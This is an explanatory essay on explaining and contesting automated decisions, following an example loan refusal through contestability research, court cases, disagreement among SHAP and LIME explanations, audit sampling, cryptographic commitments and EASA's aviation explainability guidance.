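The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Huang and Grote require only enough evidence to trigger a review, which they distinguish from enough evidence to overturn the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify a reversal. An odd counterfactual can be a good reason to review a file even if it doesn't prove the result was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues also leave aside challenges to the organisation's own norms, so their argument doesn't weaken a complaint that the model used a forbidden characteristic.

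Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model. The applicant might ask what her result would have been with debts of €9,000, another postcode or three years in her job. For a past decision, the lender would have to run these questions on the archived model. The limit is needed because someone who can ask enough questions may be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information from the answers. Since most people won't know what to ask, Huang and Grote suggest giving them a case worker who knows the law, the subject and the system.

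This would cost money, as they acknowledge. If 2 of the 100 applicants the lender refuses each day contested the decision, and each needed three hours of help, case workers would spend six hours a day on complaints. A lender could probably afford that, but an online platform that removes millions of posts could not do the same for all its users.

### What experts and organisations asked for

Three studies examined what people need in order to contest a decision, but none sampled people who had received an automated refusal. In the small study by State and colleagues, legal experts took the role of a bank's legal adviser and judged explanations of two loan refusals by a model, one correct and one incorrect. Each expert saw a global SHAP chart and two of three kinds of local explanation: a SHAP chart for the individual case, a table of counterfactual examples, or a pair of if-then rules.

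A small majority of the experts saw the counterfactual examples as a basis for contesting the decision, and no other explanation won a majority. Most experts thought that even the counterfactual examples would not let the customer check whether the refusal was lawful and fair. One liked them because a consumer could use them to verify that the bank had entered her data correctly, as the loan applicant can with the counterfactual in the letter. Whether the refusal was right or wrong made little difference to the experts' answers.

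The experts wanted written text next to the charts, and information about both the model as a whole and the individual case. Two of the six interviewees argued strongly for adding a justification. One observed that most of the explanations didn't contain the arguments a person would want to make. However, one expert thought that customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation, and another cared more about whether there was an efficient procedure.

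For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Timothée Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design from European universities and public institutions. The experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest decisions. They then considered a French welfare agency's fraud-detection algorithm from the viewpoints of the agency and of a fictional claimant the algorithm had flagged.

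The experts also distinguished between describing how a system works and giving the norms and reasons behind it, and thought that people need the norms and reasons to contest a decision. Some preferred collective challenges, such as class actions, because a claimant who wins her own case may leave the system unchanged for everyone else. Others worried that an agency with a good complaints process would be overwhelmed by complaints. Giving better reasons at the start might prevent some of these, because people could see that an unwelcome decision was acceptable.

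Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions to a 2019 Australian government consultation on AI ethics. Most came from companies and academics, and the researchers note that many perspectives are missing, especially those of vulnerable groups. According to the submissions, people need to know that a decision has been made, why it went against them, that they can challenge it and how to start. Many submitters wanted a human reviewer, and many stressed independent review from outside the organisation. They wrote little about what the explanation should contain.

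Lyons and colleagues describe the closest evidence from affected people, a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's moderation decision. Many found no instructions for starting an appeal, and some never received a reply. A better explanation of the platform's algorithm would not have solved either problem.

### Teachers and drivers in court

The school district in Houston, Texas, scored teachers by estimating how much each had improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss those with low scores. A software company calculated the scores and kept its method secret, so the teachers could not recalculate them. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court let the teachers proceed with their claim that this violated their constitutional right to due process. The court reasoned that teachers had no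 meaningful way to make sure their scores were right, though it did not find that any score was wrong.

The same court rejected the argument that using the scores at all was irrational. The district could therefore have an acceptable reason for using the system and still owe each teacher a way to check her own result. The district settled the case and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

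In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases between drivers and the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without telling them enough to answer the accusation. It argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the human involvement was not much more than symbolic and treated the closures as automated decisions. The court ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the main factors behind the decisions so that they could challenge them, and ordered Ola to disclose information about its automated profiling of drivers, including fraud probability scores. It rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold this information.

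The teachers were given a number but could not check how it was calculated, and the Uber drivers had too few facts to answer the accusation against them. A driver whose account shows "irregular trips" needs to know which trips, so that he can look for a receipt or explain a detour. A ranking of the factors in the fraud model would help him much less than a list of those trips.

### A reviewer with the power to reverse the decision

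All this information may not help the applicant if the person who reads her complaint can't change the result. In a 2021 article quoted by State and colleagues, the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban write that a right to contest is meant to correct errors, prevent or change unjust outcomes, and make decisions more predictable and consistent. A complaints officer who can only send an apology or a clearer version of the letter does none of this. Kaminski and Urban also note that the GDPR sets only a general standard for contesting a decision, so organisations have to work out most of the procedure themselves.

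They have to settle what the reviewer does. Lyons and colleagues ask whether the reviewer should check the data, examine how the algorithm worked or make a completely new decision, and which rules would apply to a new decision. The choice could determine the applicant's result. With the correct debt of €9,000, the original model would have recommended approval, but today's model would refuse her again. If the lender treats her complaint as a new application, she loses because of a model that didn't exist when she applied. The reviewer needs permission to apply the old rules to the corrected facts.

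The reviewer also needs the original file, enough time to read it, and some independence from the underwriter who agreed with the refusal. Otherwise the review can become as symbolic as Uber's. Even then, an approval after eleven months may come too late if the applicant has already taken a more expensive loan elsewhere. Some of the Australian submissions therefore proposed that reviewers be able to award compensation as well as make a new decision.

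The Houston school district acknowledged that it couldn't correct one teacher's score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score too. A reviewer could have found an obvious mistake and had no practical way to fix it. An organisation should find out whether it can correct a single result before it relies on a system to make decisions about people.

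The power to overturn a decision in a single case may not be enough when the error affects many people. For four years, Australia's government used an automated system, known as "robodebt", that matched welfare payments against tax returns and demanded repayment of supposed debts. Lyons and colleagues recount that it pressured people to prove they owed nothing, although the law required the government to prove the debt. A tribunal overturned some debts because of faults in the system itself, but the government kept using it, and many people never appealed. The government conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refund the payments only after a class action.

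The lender could face a small version of this problem. If the credit agency also failed to remove repaid loans from 30 other applicants' records, the officer who corrects one refusal should be able to have those cases reopened without waiting for the applicants to find the mistake themselves.

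## Explanations in an audit or a dispute

If the refused applicant takes her complaint to court, the lender has to explain a decision it is also defending. If the explanation leads her to the loan she had already repaid, the lender could lose the case. The lender had no such conflict when it explained the score to its underwriter, because both wanted to avoid mistakes.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call a setting adversarial when the people giving and receiving an explanation have opposing interests. They think post hoc methods can help developers find faults in their own models, but are unsuitable for explaining a refusal to someone who may challenge it. People who deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to explain themselves truthfully, because a false explanation would make others trust them less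 later. But a refused applicant usually gets one explanation and may never deal with the lender again.

### Several correct explanations of one refusal

A complex model combines dozens of inputs into a score but contains no figure for how much each input mattered, so each attribution method uses its own definition of how much an input matters. LIME measures how the output changes for cases close to the applicant's, while SHAP compares the applicant with other people.

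Different definitions produce different explanations. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to a single prediction about one person, made by an income model with 12 inputs. One version of SHAP assigned a large share of the importance to the first input, while a method called DiCE assigned the largest share to the ninth.

A complex model has no single true reason for its output, so there is no correct answer to check an explanation against. Tests can expose a method whose explanations don't depend on the model, but they can't show which of two reasonable methods is more correct. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that even the standards for faithfulness conflict. One standard counts an explanation as faithful if the model's calculation actually runs through it, while another counts it as faithful if removing what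 it names lowers the model's score. The paper suggests that an explanation's purpose can settle what it has to show, but the two sides in a dispute have different purposes.

The choice therefore falls to the lender, which picks the method, its settings and the applicants it uses for comparison. These invented figures show two SHAP attributions for the same refusal:

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants who have similar debts |
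|---|---|---|
| Average risk in the comparison group | 12% | 25% |
| Debt | +15 | +1 |
| Time in job | +7 | +8 |
| Income | −3 | −3 |
| Her estimated risk | 31% | 31% |

Both columns are correct, but an applicant who received only the second would have little reason to check her debt. Bordt and colleagues built a similar example with two population groups. When they used the whole population as the comparison group instead of one of the two groups, almost all the attribution moved from one feature to another.

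The lender also chooses the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest made the same prediction for 94 per cent of patients, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares explanations only where models' predictions agree, and attributes the remaining differences to the type of model.

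Counterfactuals leave even more explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features, using a common type of model.

Researchers have also shown that a provider can deliberately manipulate explanations. But even a lender that uses only standard methods can choose the explanation that suits it.

### How much the methods disagree

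For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets using rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the features in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

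One model, a neural network, used seven features to classify criminal defendants as high-risk or low-risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods, the correlation was negative for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, possibly because it has more features, which can be ordered in more ways. On images, however, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90.

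Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Later studies of credit data had similar results. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features across a set of loan cases, but ranked them differently. LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME shared only six of its top ten features with the SHAP methods on the German credit data. The order matters when a US lender gives an applicant four principal reasons, because it determines which four she sees.

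*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of these comparisons are unfair. Two methods may disagree because they calculate different quantities, just as a car's average speed differs from its top speed. The paper recommends treating a disagreement as evidence of a problem only after checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and treat missing information in the same way.

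This is a good reply to the claim that the methods are broken, but a weaker one to Bordt and colleagues, who acknowledge that the methods measure different things. They are concerned that the lender decides which quantity to report, and that an applicant who receives a list of reasons can't tell what the alternatives were.

An auditor could ask for several explanation methods and rely on the points where they agree. In a credit example in *XALIGN* (2026), three methods gave consistent results for the length and amount of the loan, but only partly agreed about age. The paper treats agreement as evidence of a real pattern in the model, which seems reasonable, although agreement isn't proof. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. If a model was trained this way, agreement partly reflects the developer's choice.

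### Testing the model directly

The lender can choose which attribution to present, but only within limits. Each attribution in the table is a true statement about the model if the comparison group is stated, and anyone who can run the archived model can check it. A regulator could reduce the choice by fixing the method and comparison group in advance. Any such rule would be partly arbitrary, but it would stop the lender from choosing a different explanation for each complaint.

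In court, the applicant's expert might present the first column and the lender's expert the second. The judge couldn't tell which is true by checking the arithmetic, but may not need to. If the dispute is about the repaid loan, it is more useful to find out what the original model would have recommended with a debt of €9,000, which takes a single run.

Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that explanations become redundant once an examiner can send test cases to the model. The lender has no incentive to choose explanations that reveal discrimination, so the examiner should ignore them and design her own tests. *XAudit* (2022) gives a reason not to discard them completely, because explanations substantially reduced the average number of test cases an audit required in its experiments. However, the benefit varied greatly between methods, and the theoretical worst cases were much less encouraging.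 *XAudit* also leaves audits with approximate or incorrect explanations to future research, and an auditor has to worry about such explanations in a dispute.

An interpretable model removes much of the problem, because the explanation is the model's own calculation and the lender can't choose another. The lender can still choose between several equally accurate models before it starts. Bordt and colleagues expected most of their criticism not to apply to interpretable models, but they knew of no research that had tested such models in an adversarial setting.

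In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Manuele Leonelli proposes a compromise for systems built on language models. A language model would extract facts from a person's documents, and a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, would do the reasoning. Experts would specify the network beforehand, so that someone refused a benefit could challenge a particular link in it. The proposal is conceptual, and Leonelli says that translating ordinary language into the network's variables is an unsolved problem. An error in that translation would give the network the wrong facts.

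### What an auditor needs

The applicant needs the data, reasons and rules behind one refusal, while an auditor needs to examine many decisions, including those nobody complained about. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, point out that some properties of a system, such as whether it discriminates, can be seen only by looking across individuals. They add that relying on people to check the decisions made about them is a poor safeguard against errors in their favour. For example, if an underwriter approves a friend's loan against the rules, the friend won't complain.

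Suppose an auditor takes 2,000 past applications, changes only the postcode, to one in a neighbouring district, and reruns the model. Sixty recommendations change from refusal to approval, and none change the other way. The auditor can find this pattern without reading the letters sent to the applicants. All 60 letters may have truthfully given debt and time in the job as the main reasons, because the postcode added only a point or two to each score.

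The auditor also has to establish whether the lender's stored explanations are genuine. She can replay a sample of old decisions and check that the scores and explanations match the records. If a proportion *p* of all records would fail this check, the probability that a random sample of *n* records contains at least one failure is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 5 per cent of records would fail, the chance that 59 in a row pass is 0.95^59, or about 4.8 per cent, so a sample of 59 has just over a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure. For the same chance of finding a failure, the auditor needs 299 records if the failure rate is 1 per cent and 2,995 if it is 0.1 per cent.

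If all 59 records pass, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the lender's records are faulty. But the lender handles about 100,000 applications a year, so several thousand faulty records could remain. If one record fails, the true fault rate could plausibly be as high as 8 per cent, and she should take a larger sample and find out what went wrong.

The calculation works only if the auditor draws the sample herself from a complete list of decisions. Even then, she may miss a fault that affects a small group. If a tenth of applicants are self-employed and 5 per cent of their records are faulty, a general sample of 59 has only about a one-in-four chance of including one of those records. To raise that chance to the usual 95 per cent, she needs a sample of 59 self-employed applicants.

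The auditor also has to decide how closely a replayed explanation must match the original, because explanations based on random sampling vary slightly on replay if the lender didn't store the seed. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures this variation by running the same explanation with different seeds, and counts a change as large only if it exceeds 95 per cent of the differences that the seeds alone produce. An auditor who used that threshold would wrongly fail about 5 per cent of sound records, or about three in a sample of 59. She would do better to require the seed, or to rerun each suspicious case several times before counting it as a failure.

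A match between the replayed explanation and the recorded one shows that the lender accurately recorded the explanation it produced, but not that it chose a good method, since a misleading attribution can be reproduced as reliably as a helpful one.

### What each level of access can establish

| What the auditor gets | What she can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, such as policies, test reports and decision records | Whether the lender has rules, and whether its records are complete and consistent with them | Whether the model behaves as the documents describe |
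| Decisions and explanations collected from applicants | Obvious contradictions between similar cases | Usually, whether the explanations fit the model |
| The ability to send the model test cases | How it treats cases she designs, such as the same application with another postcode | Why it behaves that way, and what it does in cases she hasn't tried |
| The model, code and data | Whether replay works, what other explanation methods show and how the lender trained the model | Which of several reasonable explanations is "correct", and whether the lending policy is acceptable |

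A consumer group might try to check explanations by collecting letters from many applicants. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) shows why this often fails. An explanation like LIME's is a simple rule that should predict the model's decisions for people similar to the applicant. To test the rule, the group has to find enough of those people and see what the model decided about them.

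The amount of data this takes is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population the rule covers. If it covers one applicant in 10,000, the lender's full 100,000 decisions a year would include only about ten relevant cases. In one constructed example, any linear explanation of certain cases is either wrong for at least a sixth of similar cases or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population, where *d* is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion.

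Loan data may be much easier than this example. The researchers think people can audit explanations from Anchors, a method that gives if-then rules, when the data are tabular and have few inputs, but their framework doesn't cover SHAP. For complex data, they conclude that outsiders who see only the decisions and explanations can't verify the explanations, and that an independent auditor needs more access to the model.

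An auditor who can submit her own test cases to a system doesn't have to wait for similar applicants to turn up. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit needs more. Kroll and colleagues rate black-box testing as the weakest of the available methods, partly because an examiner who sees an output change may not be able to tell why.

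Test cases are also informative only if the auditor tests the system that customers face. Kroll and colleagues mention that Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests. A lender could unintentionally mislead an auditor by giving her today's model when she has asked about last year's decisions.

### Committing to a model before using it

Kroll and colleagues propose cryptographic commitments as part of the solution. When the lender puts model 14 into use, its software calculates a short string of characters from the model file and a secret random number. The lender publishes the string or deposits it with a regulator. The string reveals nothing about the model, and in practice the lender can't find a different model that produces the same string.

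Eleven months later, the lender can give a court's expert the file and the random number. If the expert calculates the same string, the file is the one the lender committed to. The lender's current model would produce a different string, so the lender couldn't substitute it for the original, deliberately or by accident. The string has to leave the lender's control at the start, because otherwise the lender could calculate a new one after the complaint.

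The same technique can protect decision records. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a record system in which nobody can back-date an entry and the public can verify that secret records comply with secret rules. A daily commitment to the lender's decision records would prevent anyone from adding a more convincing underwriter's note after a complaint arrives.

Kroll and colleagues want such tools to establish what they call procedural regularity, which means that an organisation applied the same announced rules in every case and fixed them before it knew whom they would affect. A commitment to the model covers only part of this, because the lender also has to show that it used model 14 on her application. Procedural regularity doesn't make the rules good, since a lender could apply an unfair model to everyone and prove that it had done so.

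### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

A lender may be willing to commit to a model but not to show it to the applicant. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, use one to prove that a lender calculated a LIME explanation correctly:

1. The lender commits to the model's internal numbers, called weights. It also commits to the settings for LIME or makes them public.
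2. The lender and the applicant each contribute a random number. Together these determine the cases that LIME samples, so neither side can choose them.
3. The lender sends the applicant the prediction, the explanation and the proof.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights.

If the check succeeds, the applicant knows that the explanation came from the committed model and that the lender followed the stated procedure. The lender can no longer use one model for decisions and a more presentable one for explanations. It also cannot adjust LIME's settings for each complaint. This removes some of the freedom that worried Bordt and colleagues, but the lender still chose LIME and its settings at the start.

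In tests on small neural networks, creating a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes, checking it took up to 0.12 seconds, and the proof was at most 13 kilobytes. At the average of 1.17 minutes per proof, the lender would need 7.8 hours to prove explanations for a day's 400 applications one after another. The lender could do this overnight, or it could archive the model and create a proof only when someone disputes a decision.

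These networks had two layers of 16 units, and LIME used 300 sampled cases, compared with 5,000 when Ribeiro and colleagues originally timed it. Larger models and samples would take longer. Yadav and colleagues also tested a version that first finds the nearest point where the model's decision changes and explains the model there. This can give a more informative explanation when an applicant is far from the approval limit, but each proof took 4.85 minutes.

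A correctly calculated explanation may still be a poor one. The proof shows that the lender fitted LIME's straight line properly, not that the line describes the model well. Yadav and colleagues treat faithfulness and stability as separate requirements, and note that their system doesn't protect against a corrupt model. The proof also doesn't check whether the inputs were true. If the lender used a debt of €14,000 that included the €5,000 the applicant had already repaid, the proof would still pass.

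## Designing one system for both moments

If the lender buys separate tools to explain scores to its underwriters, write complaint letters and prepare for audits, it may end up with three different accounts of the same refusal. Explanations in aviation also have a range of readers, from a pilot who may have seconds to use one to a crash investigator who may spend months on one.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers both moments in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024). The paper isn't binding, and EASA warns that it is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. Companies that want approval for an AI system can use it to see what the agency is likely to expect.

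### Explanations for the pilot and the investigator

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application arrives at its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. It distinguishes two kinds by audience. Operational explainability is for people who use the system at work, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. Development and post-operations explainability is for the engineers who build the system, the authorities that certify it and the investigators who examine accidents. Everyone in this second group wants a detailed view of the system's inner workings, whereas a pilot wants to understand one decision and anticipate the next.

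The paper sets 19 objectives for explainability. The main ones for timing, detail and recording are:

| | Operational | Development and post-operations |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The developer decides when explanations appear, considering urgency, the user's needs and the effect on the operation; the user can ask for more | Investigators can retrieve the data after an accident or incident |
| Detail | Enough for the task, the situation, the user's expertise and her trust in the system | Methods that explain the model as a whole, its individual outputs, or both |
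| Reliability | A valid explanation of each relevant output, and a timely warning of unsafe conditions | Checks on whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within set limits |
| Recording | No separate objective | The system's behaviour and its interactions with the user, including the results of those checks |

Some of the explaining happens in training, because pilots who know how the system works can interpret much of its behaviour unaided. In flight, EASA wants the crew to have information before the system takes any action that affects how they conduct the operation. For example, the crew should know before the system lowers the landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft performs.

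EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation when the situation is time-critical, and would allow the explanation to come afterwards. Elsewhere, its paper recommends concise explanations when time is short. The two statements are compatible if some situations leave too little time for even a concise explanation, but EASA doesn't say how little time that is.

EASA's suggestion that users who trust the system may accept less detail is more questionable. A reviewer who trusts the system too much is likely to approve its mistakes, and a shorter explanation gives her fewer chances to notice them. A prompt to check one particular figure might help her most.

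Aviation also has a "two man rule", under which a second person checks certain decisions before anyone carries them out. Where procedures call for such a check on an AI system's decision, EASA wants the system to request it and to allow enough time for it, given how much the user has to read. The lender's underwriters do the same kind of validation, but here the developer has to plan for the reading time.

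The recording objective is the most specific. Recording should start automatically and let investigators reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs before an accident. It should also show when cooperation between the system and its user broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of what the user did at her workstation. An aircraft needs a memory unit that survives a crash, and investigators need tools that make the data readable.

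None of the 19 objectives requires the two explanations to agree. Developers may use the same technical methods for both, but a company could apparently meet every objective and still give the pilot and the investigator different reasons for the same decision.

### Four levels of detail in a control tower

One way to prevent this is to build the longer explanation around the shorter one. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for the control tower at Alicante airport in Spain. The prototype suggests the order in which aircraft should use the single runway. A model predicts when each arriving aircraft will land, and an optimisation program then looks for the order that lets the last aircraft finish soonest.

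| Level | What the controller or supervisor sees | When | Time to take it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An overview of expected traffic | Before or during operations | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | Level 1, plus the suggested change of order and its main reason | During operations | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the data that led to the change | During operations | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | Level 3, plus a log of every change in the session | Afterwards | 1 to 5 minutes |

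The designers started from a six-level scheme for military command systems, with reading times from ten seconds to more than an hour, and dropped the levels that controllers found unnecessary. At level 2, the explanation of an aircraft's place in the order is just its expected time on the runway, which a controller can compare with her own estimate. Fixed rules produce the text, so it should appear quickly and can't contain an invented reason.

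Venditti and colleagues tested the design only in early sessions with simple prototypes, so there is no evidence yet that it improves decisions. They also don't mention recording which explanations a controller opened. An investigator reading the level 4 log would know what the system had suggested, but might not know whether the controller had looked at the explanation.

The lender would have to add explanations for the refused applicant, a kind of reader neither design includes. EASA's list of people who need explanations leaves out passengers, and the Alicante system offers no explanation to an airline that wants to know why its flight waited. EASA describes explanations after the event as detailed and meant for specialists. The applicant also reads her explanation after the event, but she needs a short one in plain language.

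### From guidance to rules

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months and that the proposal was the first of two stages. EASA describes the proposal on its web page as a response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14 on human oversight. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 as the basis for the work.

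The proposal therefore affects explainability mainly by starting to turn the concept paper's ideas into formal specifications. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says the proposal focuses on which AI techniques it covers, how to classify systems, the conditions they are designed for, risk assessment and human-centred design. Because a second stage is still to come, a manufacturer probably can't yet tell exactly what a particular cockpit system will have to explain.

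Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. Issue 02 covered machine learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA (2026) explains that the new issue adds other techniques, such as symbolic AI, and "advanced automation", where the user may be remote or absent. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, reports that Issue 03 keeps the division between operational and development explainability. The post also describes two new forms of oversight. In the first, a remote person steps in when the system raises an alert. In the second, a separate oversight system replaces the human monitor.

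If nobody is there to read a real-time explanation, any later explanation has to rely entirely on the recorded data. Issue 02 noted that a fully autonomous system has no end user and so needs no operational explanation. If the lender stopped using underwriters, it could stop producing real-time explanations too, but it would still owe applicants and auditors an account of each refusal, without an underwriter's note to include in it.

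### One record, two explanations

To keep its explanations consistent, the lender should generate them all from the same decision record. The inputs, model version, score, limit, attribution and comparison group have to be identical in each. The length, vocabulary and amount of detail can differ:

- **Underwriter's screen:** "Debt €14,000: +15. Seven months in job: +7."
- **Applicant's letter:** "The main reasons were your existing debts of €14,000 and the short time you have been in your current job."
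- **Auditor's file:** the full attribution, the background rows, the code version and the random seed.

A longer version of an explanation should include every statement in the shorter one, with the same values. Nothing it adds should make the shorter one false.

Psychoula and colleagues propose using LIME for quick decisions and SHAP for compliance, which would break this rule if the lender kept only the SHAP results. Suppose LIME ranks the applicant's short time in the job as the main reason for refusal. The underwriter checks the employment dates, finds them correct and agrees with the refusal. Eleven months later, the lender sends a letter based on SHAP that gives debt as the main reason.

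Both lists may describe the model fairly, but the letter gives the false impression that the underwriter saw debt as the main problem. When the applicant proves that €5,000 of the debt was a loan she had repaid, the lender can't understand why its own reviewer missed this. Her lawyer may also obtain a copy of the screen, and the lender would then have to explain to a court why it gave two different reasons for one refusal.

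A short explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. To guard against this, the software could show every factor that added at least as many points as the gap between the score and the limit. The refused applicant was 6 points over the limit, so the screen would show her debt (15 points) and her time in the job (7 points). For someone only 1 point over, it would also show a postcode that added 2 points. This is only a rough filter, because the points attributed to a factor don't show exactly what would happen if that factor changed. Very close to the limit, a dozen factors might qualify, and the most useful short message is then that the case is borderline.

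The lender should store what the underwriter saw as well as the attribution. The explanation may have loaded after she decided, or come from an earlier version of the application. A warning may have been off the bottom of her screen. An image of the screen proves that the explanation was there, but not that she read it, so the lender also needs to record her own reasons for the decision.

An auditor may later use a slower method that reveals a fault nobody could have seen at the time. The lender should date such results and add them to the file, leaving the original explanation in place.

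### Reasons added later

US courts have long dealt with public bodies that defend a decision with better reasons than they gave at the time. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to give a company's managers the same terms as other shareholders for converting shares they bought during its reorganisation. It relied on earlier court rulings about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those rulings didn't support the refusal, and would not uphold it on grounds that the Commission might have used but hadn't.

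The Commission then reconsidered the case, reached the same result for reasons drawn from its own experience, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. The rule thus allows a public body to reach the same result again, but only by making a new decision for reasons that people can challenge.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court applied the rule to a much larger decision. In 2017 the department ended a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children, saying the programme was unlawful. After a lower court found this explanation inadequate, a new secretary issued a memorandum in 2018 defending the decision with further reasons, including policy ones.

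The Supreme Court held that the department could either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision for new reasons. The secretary had kept the original decision, so the court disregarded the reasons she had added. It wanted the public to trust that official reasons were more than convenient positions for a lawsuit, and it didn't want opponents to have to answer reasons that kept changing. Justice Kavanaugh disagreed, arguing that the rule against later reasons should exclude only those that lawyers invent during litigation, and that the head of a department may supply her own.

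The rule binds only US public bodies, but both of the court's concerns also apply to private lenders. A lender responding to a complaint has a motive to look for a more convenient reason for its decision, and an applicant who has disproved one reason shouldn't then face another.

New reasons are harder to identify when a model made the recommendation, because the model produced only a figure, 31 per cent, and no reasons. If the lender replays the archived model and computes an attribution, it describes a calculation that had already taken place, which resembles the fuller explanation that the court allows. An attribution from today's model is a new reason, because that model had no part in the refusal. Changing the comparison group after the complaint is a borderline case, which the lender can avoid by committing to a method and comparison group when it introduces each model.

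Language models don't fit the rule well. If the lender asks a model today why it recommended refusal last year, the model generates a new answer, however plausible it sounds. The text stored at the time is closer to an original reason, but it may not describe what influenced the recommendation. US case law partly addresses this problem too. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent back a decision to ask about citizenship in the census because the reason given for it appeared contrived. Before relying on a language model's stored reasons, a lender should likewise test whether they match the model's behaviour.

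The rule suits the underwriter much better, since nobody can rerun her decision. At 100 cases a day, she has reviewed more than 20,000 applications since the refusal and is unlikely to remember this one. She wrote "debt too high, no guarantor" in her note. She can fairly add that by "too high" she meant more than a third of income, if that was the lender's standard at the time. If she now says she was also worried about the applicant's change of job, the lender shouldn't use this to defend the refusal.

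Sometimes a good reason turns up later. If the lender discovers a forged payslip while handling the complaint, it doesn't have to grant the loan just because its original reason for refusing was wrong. It should withdraw that reason, make a new decision with its own date, and let the applicant respond. This takes longer than adding a sentence to the old letter, but it lets her contest the accusation instead of first seeing it in a court filing.

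### Brevity, secrecy and cost

In the CERRE report, Maxwell and Dumas describe a conflict between brevity and completeness in GDPR privacy notices. A regulator may see a short notice as easy to understand or as hiding something important, so companies often disclose too much. Maxwell and Dumas recommend documenting why the designers chose a particular explanation and which alternatives they rejected, so that the organisation can defend the choice later.

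Layered explanations like those in the Alicante design reduce the conflict. If an underwriter always reads a 40-word summary and opens the full 100-word explanation in a quarter of cases, her average reading time falls from 25 seconds to about 16, which saves the team nearly an hour a day over 400 applications. However, she may miss something decisive if it appears only in the full explanation and she doesn't open it.

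Warnings therefore belong in the top layer. EASA's idea of checking whether inputs fall within the range where the developer has established the system's performance would work well here. If the lender trained its model mostly on people with long credit records, the screen could show "Short credit record: model less reliable" above the score. The same warning belongs in the applicant's letter.

Secrecy matters much less on the underwriter's screen than in the applicant's letter, which could reveal trade secrets. If the lender's model were linear and the letter stated that a debt €7,500 above average added 15 points, a competitor could work out that each €1,000 adds 2 points. The letter can usually rank the factors without giving the points. In the EU, the authority or court decides whether trade secrecy justifies withholding anything more.

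Lenders also worry that applicants will use explanations to game the model. Whether this is a problem depends on what applicants change. Someone who pays off €5,000 of debt after reading her letter has probably become a safer borrower, while someone who moves the debt into a relative's name has changed the score but not the risk. Fraud checks are more vulnerable, since a fraudster who learns that the bank blocks a fifth payment within an hour will make only four.

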